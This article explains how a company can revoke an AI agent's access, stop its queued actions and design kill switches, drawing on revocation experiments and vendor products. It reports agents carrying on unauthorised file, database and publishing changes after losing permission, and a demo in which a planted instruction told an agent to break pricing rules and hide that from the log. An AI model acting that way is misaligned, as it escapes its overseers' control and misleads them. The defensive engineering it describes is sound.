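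The result is the time until the last service cuts the agent off, but the agent can do more damage in a service that cuts it off sooner. An extra hour of reading old orders may be harmless, while a minute of payments costs €4,200. The company should therefore also calculate the exposure for each service. The formula covers only new requests, and work that a service has already accepted may still go ahead.

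D is usually the hardest number to find. It must be measured up to when the service refuses the agent, which can be long after the service received the revocation.

### When delivery succeeds but access continues

Liu and colleagues studied this difference with agents whose requests pass through several gateways. Each gateway keeps its own record of what an agent may do, so the revocation has to change every record. They divide the process into six stages:

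| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer hasn't sent it |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed event | The event is still waiting |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The receiver hasn't stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The gateways don't have it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt | An action may still get through |
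| C5 | No forbidden action took effect during a set period | An unlisted gateway or later request may get through |

They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway has confirmed the block, and a separate check shows that no forbidden action took effect during the period.

Records that end at C3 can't confirm that a revocation is complete. Suppose two revocations have identical records up to that point. In the first, every gateway then installs the block. In the second, the connection to one gateway fails and the agent's next action goes through. Anyone who looks only at the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both, so they will either wrongly call the second revocation complete or fail to confirm the first.

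The main experiment used 16 machines on AWS, including eight gateways in three data centre zones. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, acted as the issuer and pushed revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database, whose own records showed which actions had taken effect.

The researchers revoked the access and then sent 225 calls to the gateways. In the normal case, the gateways refused all of them. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only the messages from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged each revocation to Keycloak and stored it, but its gateways never received it. They accepted all 112 calls sent to them, and each call created a file or a database entry. The other four gateways refused their 113 calls.

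This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 on a second set of 16 machines. After the researchers removed the firewall rule, the missing revocations got through and the gateways refused everything. The gateways, files and database had worked properly throughout, so the missing message explains the difference.

The identical results aren't surprising, since the researchers assigned the calls to gateways in advance. The proportion, 112 of 225 calls (49.78%), would have been a quarter if the blocked receiver had handled a quarter of the calls. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

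They repeated the test with different software for checking permissions and interrupting messages. One of two checkpoints missed the revocation, and its 112 calls again took effect. A fault in the original gateway software is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the second test ran on a single machine.

Polling worked when the receiver had not already acknowledged the event. The gateway behind a polling receiver allowed calls until the receiver polled for new events, and then refused all 225. But polling can't repair a failed push if the receiver has acknowledged the event, because Keycloak no longer treats that event as pending and won't send it again. A company that sets up polling as a backup should check that events stay available until the gateways confirm them.

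### What a live agent did with the leftover access

The calls in the main experiment came from a fixed list. To see what an agent would do when it lost access, Liu and colleagues ran an existing test agent on ten tasks involving files and databases. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call. The agent could then retry, switch tools, change its plan or stop.

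They ran each task twice with a working revocation and twice with one that the receivers stored but the gateways never enforced:

| Result after the revocation | Gateways enforced it | Gateways didn't enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

Refusal seems to have made the agent give up fairly soon, with fewer than two further calls per run on average. Without enforcement, it kept working and averaged about 19. The two totals therefore cover different sets of attempts, and their ratio isn't a useful measure of risk. Many of the 344 calls changed nothing, and in two runs the agent's further calls had no lasting effect.

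The agent also completed only four tasks correctly across 60 runs, some of which involved no revocation. If anything, this makes the result a little more worrying, because an agent can change files and databases even when it fails its task. A newer model might make fewer calls, or cause more changes with the same number of calls.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their findings. They tested one kind of connection failure in one cloud region, using one version of Keycloak with an experimental event feature. They also wrote the software that connected Keycloak's events to the agents' permissions. The live test used one model on one machine. The results don't show how common incomplete revocation is among real agent systems, and Liu and colleagues don't blame Keycloak for the gap.

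### The cost of waiting for proof

Liu and colleagues also built a program that collects the receipts and decides whether a revocation is complete. It uses a fixed list of gateways and expected calls, and watches for a fixed period. It can report that the revocation is complete within those limits, that some gateways haven't confirmed it, that evidence about the effects is missing, or that a forbidden call got through. A violation stays in the report even if a receipt arrives later. If the invoice agent made a payment at 1:20 and the gateway confirmed the block at 1:25, the report would still show the payment.

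The revocation was complete in only one of eight prepared cases. A rule that accepted storage by the receiver as proof of completion wrongly approved the other seven. A rule that required receipts from all gateways still wrongly approved five, while the full check made no mistakes. The cases came from the program's own test set, so they mostly illustrate how the rules differ and aren't independent evidence of how accurate the program would be elsewhere.

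The program took about 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways, and about 10.2 seconds to store the results of 10,000 calls. Neither delay would matter much to a company with three services. The program relies on the issuer's records and its own stored data, so an attacker who could change either might make it falsely report success.

Giving gateways a second route for receiving revocations can reduce the number of calls that get through, but it uses more messages. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, the researchers blocked the normal route to 20% of them. Gateways accepted an average of 0.88 calls each after the revocation when they could also get missing revocations by another route, compared with 50.5 when they instead checked a central log every ten seconds. The second route used about eight messages per gateway, and the log used six.

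When the researchers suppressed half of the normal routes, the system with a second route still accepted only 1.66 calls per gateway. But it needed 9.5 messages, which they report as a failure because they had set a limit of 8.1 beforehand. A company whose agent can pay €4,200 a minute might accept the extra messages. The comparison used simplified models of each method, so the company would have to measure the actual overhead in its own system.

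### Checking each service

For the invoice agent, the administrator starts the check with the inventory of its credentials and needs evidence from the mail service, the payment service and the gateway to the accounting database. If a service runs behind several gateways, the administrator has to check each one, because a test request might reach a gateway that has received the revocation while the next request reaches one that hasn't.

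The most direct evidence is a refused request. The company can copy ERNW's method and send a harmless request with one of the agent's old tokens every ten seconds until the service refuses it. This could be a request to read one test order from the accounting database or to pay €0 to a test supplier through the payment service. The administrator has to check the reason for the refusal, because the payment service might accept the token but reject the amount.

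A thief could steal a saved copy of the agent's token, so it's safer to have a small program on the agent's own server send the test requests with the token already there. Testing from the server also avoids a misleading result from an address rule, which would refuse a test from the administrator's laptop whether or not the revocation had worked.

Logs can provide further evidence. In November, Okta (2026) added a log entry that appears when its gateway refuses an agent because someone deactivated the agent after Okta issued its token. The administrator can match the entry to the deactivation. Okta doesn't create this entry for missing, malformed or expired tokens, so its presence is fairly good evidence that the block itself works. If no entry appears, the administrator learns very little, because the agent may have stopped trying or may be using a route that doesn't pass through the gateway.

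In Entra, an administrator can check the sign-in logs beforehand to see which of the agent's logins produced CAE tokens. If the agent's mailbox token is an ordinary one, an event may not stop it, so the administrator should use the token's full remaining lifetime in the formula.

The company should also check for any agent activity after the revocation. For payments, this means checking the payment service's or the bank's records. The agent's own log is weaker evidence, because a faulty or hijacked program may not record everything it does. The administrator should keep watching until any token the revocation might have missed has expired. If tokens last one hour and the login closed at 1:10, that means watching until 2:10.

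If a service doesn't confirm the block, the administrator should assume the agent can still use the service. Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new tool calls until the receipts arrive, sending calls through a service that checks each one, or ending the affected tasks. For the invoice agent, the company could block the route between the agent's server and the payment service, or ask the payment provider to suspend the account the payments come from. Suspending the account would also hold up legitimate payments, but few are likely at 1:10 a.m.

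The company needs a similar check when it restores access after a false alarm. When an administrator re-enables a disabled user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept the user again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40, according to Microsoft. If the company had disabled the agent's user account, the agent could regain access to the accounting database before its mailbox, and pay an invoice without seeing an email that cancelled the order. The company should therefore wait until every service accepts the agent before letting it continue.

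## Stopping sub-agents, queued jobs and pending actions

Money can still leave the company's account at 1:30 a.m. even if every service is refusing the invoice agent's requests by 1:15. Revocation blocks only requests that arrive after it takes effect. The agent may already have given work to another agent, or a service may have accepted a request that it will carry out later without checking the token again. A pending action is work that a service or queue has accepted but not yet carried out when somebody revokes the agent's access.

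### A payment queued a minute before the cut

Suppose the payment service puts accepted payments in a queue, and every half hour a separate program, the queue worker, sends them to the bank in one batch.

1. At 1:09 the agent asks to pay €4,200. The payment service looks up the token, finds it valid, puts the payment in the queue and replies that it has accepted it.
2. At 1:10 the administrator disables the agent's login, removes its payment permission and revokes its tokens.
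3. A few seconds later the agent asks for another payment, and the service refuses.
4. At 1:30 the worker logs in to the bank with the payment service's own credentials and sends the €4,200.

All the controls worked. The bank never receives the agent's token, and the worker doesn't check the agent's permission because the service already did so at 1:09. At one payment a minute, about ten payments, worth €42,000, are waiting in the queue by 1:10. The earlier formula for remaining exposure would give only a few seconds here, because it counts only new requests.

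Killing the agent's program doesn't help, because the queue belongs to the payment service. Cancelling the task might help, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a confirmed cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other, cancellation is only a request. The worker may already be sending the batch when the request arrives.

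The worker could instead check, just before it sends each payment, whether the agent that requested it still has permission to pay. Each queue entry then has to record which agent made the request and under which permission. A cruder method is to pause the worker, remove the agent's payments by hand and restart the worker, but this delays everyone else's payments. Either method can stop the ten payments only because they were queued instead of sent immediately.

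Other pending work needs similar treatment:

| Pending work | Why it can continue | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment in the queue | The worker uses the payment service's credentials | A check before sending, or removing the entry |
| A failed payment due for another attempt | The service retries it automatically, perhaps hours later | The same check at every attempt |
| A scheduled job that the agent created | The scheduler starts it under its own account | Disabling the job, or checking its creator when it starts |
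| Money reserved but not yet collected | The service needs no new decision to collect it | A check at collection, or a reservation that expires |
| A reply from an outside system that triggers an action | It arrives with the outside system's credentials | Refusing replies to the agent's tasks |
| A task given to another agent | The other agent has its own token | Withdrawing the authority that the first agent passed on |

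### Passing authority down a chain

Delegation means passing on some authority, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. The finance manager might authorise the invoice agent, which asks a supplier-checking agent to verify bank details. That agent might ask a third, run by another company, to search a business register. South calls this recursive delegation and argues that each step should narrow the permissions. The invoice agent can pay suppliers, but the supplier checker only needs to read their records, and the third agent only needs one supplier's name.

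A service at the end of the chain has to verify the whole path back to the manager. South recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. With both names, a service can refuse the agent without also refusing the manager.

There are two main ways to narrow a token. In OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the agent requests a weaker token from the issuer and gives it to the sub-agent. This takes an extra exchange of messages, but the issuer has a record of every token and can refuse to issue more. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. A sub-agent can restrict the token further but can't remove the restrictions it came with. The second method suits agents from different organisations that start working together at short notice.

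It also makes the tokens hard to recall, because the issuer has no record of the narrowed tokens or who holds them. South describes revocation in such systems as largely unsolved, since there is no clear way to send a revocation immediately down a chain of tokens that agents may already have passed on.

Each of the linked tokens described earlier refers to the one it came from, so services could refuse the whole family at once, but only after learning that somebody has withdrawn the original. Changing the issuer's signing key would also invalidate the tokens, along with every other agent's tokens signed with that key. Tokens expire without anyone having to notify the services, so those that agents can narrow offline should be especially short-lived or limited to a few uses.

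Token exchange can also prolong access if the issuer gives every exchanged token a full lifetime without checking whether the first agent still has a working login. Suppose tokens last five minutes and the invoice agent gets its last one just before 1:10. Just before 1:15, it can exchange that token for a sub-agent's token that lasts until 1:20. The sub-agent can then do the same for a third agent, which keeps its access until 1:25. To prevent this, the issuer should refuse exchanges for disabled agents and never let a new token outlast the one it came from.

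For chains that cross organisations, South points to the Shared Signals Framework and to OpenID Provider Commands, which let an issuer directly instruct a service to end an account's access. Both help only if the service can identify which tokens came from the withdrawn agent.

South also warns that revoking a compromised agent's credentials may leave its registration and trust relationships in place at other organisations, where someone might be able to use them later. The company has to get those removed as well.

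### Sub-agents that also work for someone else

Disabling every agent that received authority from the invoice agent would be the simplest response, but it could also stop work that has nothing wrong with it. The supplier checker may also work for the purchasing department, which authorised it separately, and disabling it at 1:10 would stop purchasing's checks too.

Leaving the supplier checker alone isn't right either, because it may use purchasing's authority to complete a half-finished job from the invoice agent. Zhu and Wang call this laundering, because the work continues under a permission that nobody gave for it.

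VERA, a method for revoking links in a network of delegated permissions, is meant to avoid withdrawing too much authority. It removes only the authority that depends on the revoked link and keeps any that another valid path supports. This determines which agents may continue, but the company still has to deal with the jobs and messages that were sent under the revoked authority.

Zhu and Wang's own method records which permissions each piece of work could rely on, and which it actually uses. Call the invoice agent's permission A and purchasing's permission B. If either is enough for a job, the record lists {A} and {B}. If the job needs both, it lists {A, B}. When the company withdraws A:

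- A job that uses A but could use B may continue only after a new authorisation decision under B. The decision must cover the same remaining work and nothing more.
- A job that needs both must stop. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, the system refused such a job when it presented only B.
- A job that uses only B isn't affected.

If purchasing had also asked for a check of the same supplier's bank details, the supplier checker could finish that check under B. It couldn't use B to pay the invoice, because purchasing never gave it permission to pay anyone.

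The company has to keep these records from the start. If it logs only that the supplier checker read a record, nobody can tell at 1:10 whose job the checker was doing, and the company has to choose between stopping too much and stopping too little. For work that can move money, stopping too much for a few hours is probably better.

### Stop controls that let actions through

Many companies build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the model and its tools and can pause, cancel or time out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

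Khan, an independent researcher, first set out what an operator would expect:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that somebody rejects never takes effect.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action.
- Nothing takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee this. Khan infers it from the controls' names, the documentation and practical guides, and leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a design choice.

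None of the six met all the expectations. Five can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. CrewAI asks for a review only after a tool has run, so Khan couldn't test it for this fault, but its actions could still take effect after a cancellation or a deadline.

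Some frameworks avoided some of the faults. Both versions of LangGraph could repeat an action when a run resumed, but three other frameworks didn't. OpenAI's software doesn't allow a time limit on certain tools that it can't interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a workflow engine designed to survive crashes. It didn't repeat completed actions, but it had the other faults.

These tests used no language models, so Khan also ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks likely to trigger the approval fault. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. LangGraph failed to prevent this every time a model requested the relevant actions together, so the results differ because some models did that more often than others.

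The models are fairly old, and the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On a public set of customer service tasks, models made 71 groups of requests that included an action needing approval. Khan's main tests combined such an action with a harmless lookup, but none of these 71 groups did. However, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 groups contained two or more changes. When Khan chose tasks that naturally need two separate actions, such as deploying software and sending a notification, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An agent that pays an invoice and emails the supplier could easily do the same.

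Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before the agent's tool carries it out. The tool submits the action with an identifier for the run and a key for the action. SoundGate then releases it, holds it for a person's decision or refuses it. It refuses actions that somebody has rejected, actions it has already released and anything from a cancelled run. If the company cancels the invoice agent's run at 1:10, a tool still preparing a payment may finish its calculations, but it won't get permission to pay.

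With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. Khan also ran 20 customer service conversations in which every change received immediate approval. SoundGate released all 20 submitted changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash took about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time most payments take.

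SoundGate covers only the actions that tools submit to it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool keeps working as before and nobody gets a warning. Khan also tested blocking the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Other routes, such as a shared file that another program acts on, need their own restrictions.

SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released. For some payments, a service first authorises the amount and collects it later. SoundGate can check each stage separately, but if it refuses the collection, the authorisation remains until somebody cancels it.

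Random tests and formal checks of the gate's design found two faults, one of which could have released the same action twice. Khan fixed both.

### Cancelling, cutting and fencing

SoundGate can refuse everything from one cancelled run, but the invoice agent's authority may have spread across several services. Zhu and Wang set two conditions for deciding that a grant of authority can no longer cause anything new. First, every service on a complete list must reject new actions that depend on the grant. Second, the company must have accounted for every such action that a service accepted before it began rejecting them. Work under other grants can continue, and the definition doesn't require anyone to undo completed actions.

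They distinguish three steps:

- **Cancelling** asks a task to stop.
- **Cutting** retires the grant at the issuer, so that nobody can get new authority from it.
- **Fencing** puts a barrier at the service that carries out the action, which then rejects anything that depends on the retired grant.

To compare them, Zhu and Wang used a separate program to schedule an action before anyone tried to stop it. The program confirmed the cancellation but then presented the action anyway.

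| Steps taken | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelling and cutting | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelling, cutting and fencing | 2 | Rejected in both |

Cutting off access failed because the program already had its authority and the service had no barrier to block it. The fence also worked in two other cases, when the system restarted and when a program had loaded its data before the cutoff.

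These cases come from a set of 17, which all gave the expected result. They ran locally, with harmless records as the actions, and didn't use a real payment service or agent protocol. The results follow from the rules that Zhu and Wang wrote, so the test mainly shows that their software works as designed. It doesn't show how easily a company could add a fence to an existing service.

It's harder to confirm that nothing is left when several services are involved. Suppose the payment service checks its outgoing messages at 1:11, finds none and then sends one. The system that passes payments to the bank checks its incoming messages just before this one arrives. Both correctly report no messages while a payment is on its way. Even receipts from every gateway, as in the six-stage test described earlier, wouldn't account for that payment.

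Zhu and Wang therefore give every transfer between services its own identifier. Each transfer needs a matching record that the receiver accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. The company then gets one of three results: the grant is finished, something is still active, or the evidence is incomplete. If the evidence is incomplete, waiting longer doesn't prove that the grant is finished. If an outside payment provider offers no way to list or block pending payments, the evidence stays incomplete even if the provider confirms a cancellation promptly.

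The definition also depends on where the service makes its last authorisation decision. Zhu and Wang count an action as committed once it can go ahead without another decision. If the payment service makes its last decision when a payment enters the queue, the payment from 1:09 is already committed. The company could then correctly declare the grant finished at 1:15, even though the money would still leave at 1:30. If the worker instead decides as each payment leaves the queue, the fence stops the 1:09 payment.

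### Checking authority when the action takes effect

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) puts the check at the moment the action takes effect. The service needs at least one complete and current justification for that exact action. The permission must still be valid, the facts behind it must not have changed, and any required earlier steps must be complete. The service checks this and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nobody can withdraw the permission in between.

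In one experiment, five models each had to fix two software bugs and publish the fixes, doing each task twice. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production (the live software), the owner withdrew the approval without telling the agent. One version of the publishing system checked only that the software it was about to change was still in the expected state. It published all twelve fixes that agents sent it, four each from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published nothing through this version. The other version also checked the approval when publishing, and none of the fixes with withdrawn approval reached production.

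With the check, the three stronger models published to a staging area in 11 of their 12 runs. They had separate permission to do so, and their instructions named it as the alternative. The company could similarly let the invoice agent put a refused payment on a list for the finance staff.

The contrast between twelve and none isn't surprising, since only one version checked the approval. A second experiment gives a better idea of how agents behave when their authority changes. Agents carried out tasks on local services under an instruction to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, an approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check:

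| Model | No notice of the change | Notice given | Agent could ask for the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Claude Fable 5 followed the same pattern, acting without authorisation in 17 of 22 runs without a notice and in none of 23 with one. Its provider refused to answer in the remaining runs. So it's worth telling an agent that it has lost its permission, but the company can't rely on this. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, the agent had sent the change before the notice could arrive. Letting agents ask for the status helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but it helped most of the others very little because they often didn't ask.

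A company can also miss the problem if it measures only whether tasks succeed. In a customer service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. In the runs without the check, four of the five models still made the change every time, and the benchmark gave them full marks.

The check has to cover the exact action as well as the agent's permission. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security notices about coding agents and similar products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting an approved script before it ran. The same thing could happen with a queued payment if somebody edited the bank account number after the manager approved the payment.

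Checking each fact separately can also go wrong. Suppose the manager approves an invoice for €4,200, and the supplier then raises it to €42,000. The manager approves the new version but withdraws that approval a minute later. The first approval is still valid, and the second was for the current version of the invoice. A service that checks separately for a valid approval and a current version could combine the two and pay €42,000 without a valid approval for that amount. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

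The CommitGate program selects and checks the evidence. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to a typical check, and on average less than a millisecond to a complete request, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that also checked authority, so these figures don't include all the time a check would add to a system that had none.

The guarantee is weaker when one service manages approvals and another carries out the action. The approval service then issues a reservation that the other service can use once, for one exact action, before it expires. The reservation can remain usable after somebody revokes the approval. If it lasts 30 seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to a second, a payment could still go through 32 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. To stop payments immediately, the company would need reservations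 it can revoke, or a way for both services to complete the action together.

### Placing the last check

All three designs check the authority behind an action at the last point where something can still prevent it, and all three depend on every action going through that check. Khan's gate covers only the tools that use it, Zhu and Wang's design needs a complete list of services and connections, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover any route around the protected service. Khan expects that the most work in using SoundGate will be finding all the relevant tools in a real company's software, but the experiments don't measure that work.

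If the invoice company uses an outside payment provider, it probably can't add a check to the provider's queue. But it can put its own queue in front, hold each payment there for ten minutes, and check the agent's permission before sending it. If somebody raises the alarm at 1:10, the company can still stop the payments the agent has requested since 1:00, worth about €42,000. A longer hold would stop more payments but delay all of them, which matters little for invoices the agent pays overnight. As with a gateway, the agent must have no other way to reach the provider.

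If the worker checks the permission, pauses and then sends the payment, the administrator could withdraw the permission during the pause. The worker should therefore check the permission and mark the payment as sent in a single database operation. If the administrator withdraws the permission before that operation, the payment stays in the queue. If the withdrawal comes after it, the payment counts as sent, and somebody has to ask the bank about it.

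A payment marked as sent may not have reached the bank, because the worker could have crashed before contacting it. The company has to compare its records with the bank's before it tries again, or it may pay twice.

The same check can cover the rest of the agent's pending work. Before starting a job, the scheduler can check that the agent behind it is still enabled. The gateway to the accounting database can refuse requests from the supplier checker that list the invoice agent as their source of authority, and still accept the requests it makes for purchasing. If the worker, the scheduler or the gateway can't tell whether the authority is still valid, it should hold the work until somebody can.

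## Deciding who may trigger the shutdown, and rehearsing it

These checks block the agent only after a person or program withdraws its authority. An administrator who gets a call at 1:10 a.m. shouldn't have to wonder whether they may stop the invoice run, or how much of it to stop. The company can decide both beforehand.

A person can trigger the shutdown, or a monitoring system can do it automatically when the agent breaks a rule. The response can also be graduated, which means that it starts small and grows with the risk. For the invoice agent, the company could prepare four steps:

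| Step | What changes | What the agent can still do | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow it down | The payment service accepts one payment every ten minutes instead of one a minute | Everything, but it pays much more slowly | Lift the limit |
| Remove write access | The services refuse payments, changes to records and outgoing email | Read invoices and match them to orders | Restore the permissions |
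| Suspend it | The issuer refuses new tokens, and every service refuses the old ones | Nothing through those services | Re-enable it after a review |
| Revoke everything | The company also replaces credentials, withdraws delegated authority and clears the queue | Nothing through any access on the inventory | Set up its access again |

The payment service or a gateway has to enforce the slower pace, because a faulty program may ignore a request to slow down.

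### How fast a person can respond

Suppose the monitoring system detects the wrong payments two minutes after they start and phones an administrator. The administrator takes five minutes to wake up and answer, then four more to log in, read the alert and remove the payment permission. By then the agent has made about 11 payments, worth €46,200. If the monitoring system removes the permission itself, the loss is about two payments, or €8,400. If it only slows the agent and the administrator removes the permission, at most one more payment goes out in the meantime, for a total of up to €12,600.

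In nine minutes, a faster agent making 10 calls a second would make 5,400 calls. Enterprise DNA's *ServiceNow Adds Kill Switch to AI Agent Control Tower* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows, opened a customer event in May with the story of an agent that gained extra permissions and carried out a deletion in nine seconds. The story is a sales anecdote, but nobody on call could have reacted in that time.

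A manual trigger is therefore enough only if the company can bear what the agent might do while a person responds. If it can bear a loss of at most €20,000 after the alarm, the invoice agent pays too quickly for a manual trigger, because nine minutes of payments total €37,800. The company could automate the first step. It could also limit the agent to one invoice every two minutes on ordinary nights, which would cut the nine-minute loss to about €18,900.

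In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that their users can't intervene in time. They argue that the responsible person should decide in advance what the system may do, much as an investor sets the prices at which a broker may trade. They acknowledge that written rules leave things out. A limit on amounts and a list of approved suppliers would both let through a payment for goods that never arrived.

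### Ten false alarms for each real one

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any given day. Each day, a detector catches 99% of the agents that do something harmful and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of those that don't.

On an average day there are 0.1 harmful agent-days, and the detector catches 0.099 of them. The other 999.9 agent-days are harmless and produce about one false alarm. If p is the share of agent-days that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then:

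```
false alarms per real alarm = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)
                            = 0.001 × 0.9999 / (0.99 × 0.0001)
                            = 10.1
```

So an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real. The table shows what happens over a year if one of the numbers changes:

| Harmful agent-days | Detector catches | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | False per real |
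|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 36 | 365 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 33 | 365 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 36 | 3,650 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 361 | 365 | 1 |

The false-alarm rate affects this ratio far more than the detection rate does, because almost every agent-day is harmless. According to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, the security company CrowdStrike claims that its Falcon Guardian product detects 99% of prompt attacks, which use text to manipulate a model, and responds in under 100 milliseconds. A buyer should also ask for the false-alarm rate on its own agents' ordinary work.

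Suppose revoking everything and setting it up again costs €600 in staff time, while pausing an agent and checking it costs €50. Revoking everything at each of the year's 401 alarms would cost about €241,000. Pausing the agent each time, and revoking everything only for the 36 real alarms, would cost about €42,000.

For an agent like the invoice agent, waiting for a person before doing anything would be worse than either option. The nine-minute delay costs €37,800 if the alarm is real. At a 9% chance of that, the expected loss is about €3,400 per alarm, compared with €50 for a pause. These figures support an automatic first step that is easy to reverse. The case for a pause would be weaker for an agent whose work is urgent, such as one that answers emergency calls.

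The calculation assumes alarms come one at a time. If a big supplier changes its invoice format, hundreds of agents might set off the detector in the same minute, and an attacker could deliberately cause a similar flood of alarms to halt the company's work. One safeguard is to let the monitoring system suspend at most 20 agents an hour by itself and only slow down the rest until a person decides whether to suspend them.

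People also stop reading alarms when there are too many. About one a day is manageable, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce ten a day, nearly all false. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a flood of requests for human review should automatically narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver.

### Graduated response or a single hard stop

In May, ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, promised a kill switch that could pause, redirect or stop any agent in a single action. Fortune (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent received a planted instruction to ignore its pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced what it had done in every system it had touched and opened a high-priority security incident. The attack was simulated, so the demonstration doesn't show how long a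 real company's slowest service would take to start refusing the agent's requests.

By September ServiceNow was putting more weight on judgment. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that Bhakti Pitre, who runs the company's AI security products, said a kill switch is "not just a button". An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. If an agent is allowed to give discounts of up to 10% and a planted instruction makes it give 100%, Pitre would shut it down. Before doing so, the business using the agent should know which of its processes depend on it. ServiceNow can map these processes, and it can reduce an agent's permissions instead of removing them all.

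CrowdStrike argues for a hard stop. Its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told CNBC that the choice is "very binary", in that a company either kills the agent or doesn't, and then reports on it. CrowdStrike's software can detect what an agent is doing, but a person has to decide both to cut it off and to let it back in, according to *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026).

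A single hard stop is easier to use under pressure, because a tired administrator doesn't have to choose between four steps and can't choose one that is too weak. For example, if somebody has hijacked the invoice agent, removing only its write access still lets the attacker read the finance manager's mail. But people hesitate to use a switch that stops everything, especially when nine alarms in ten are false.

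The company can let the monitoring system slow the agent or remove its write access within seconds, and give the administrator one prepared command that revokes all of the agent's access. The administrator should use that command immediately if there are signs of a takeover, such as a login from an unknown machine, and otherwise investigate first.

A company also has to check which of these products' controls it can use today:

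| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: block an agent's access to its AI models through a gateway | Available since 3 November 2026 |
| CrowdStrike: end the agent's process on its computer | Planned "soon", without a date |
| CrowdStrike: contain agents across cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers | In development |
| ServiceNow: stop an agent and revoke its permissions from one screen | Shown in May 2026, with general release expected in August |

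The CrowdStrike entries follow EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). Subin describes a broader tool that also blocks agents from relaunching and cuts off their network access. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the feature as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment, which fits the EconoTimes account better. The ServiceNow date comes from APMdigest's *ServiceNow expands AI Control Tower* (2026). ServiceNow advertises that the same product can detect an agent that exceeds its permissions and shut it down in real time.

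Blocking model access is a useful addition to revocation but can't replace revocation. Without its model, the invoice agent can't decide to pay another invoice, even with an API key that the issuer can't revoke. But its tokens still work, so a thief could use them, and payments already in the queue still go out. The block also fails if the agent can reach a model without going through the gateway.

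### What a broad shutdown can break

Stopping many agents at once is riskier than stopping one. Microsoft expects that a mass shutdown may cause some products to fail, including agents built in Copilot Studio and the Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which suggests changes to access policies. The helpdesk and security team may then get more requests for help just when they are busiest.

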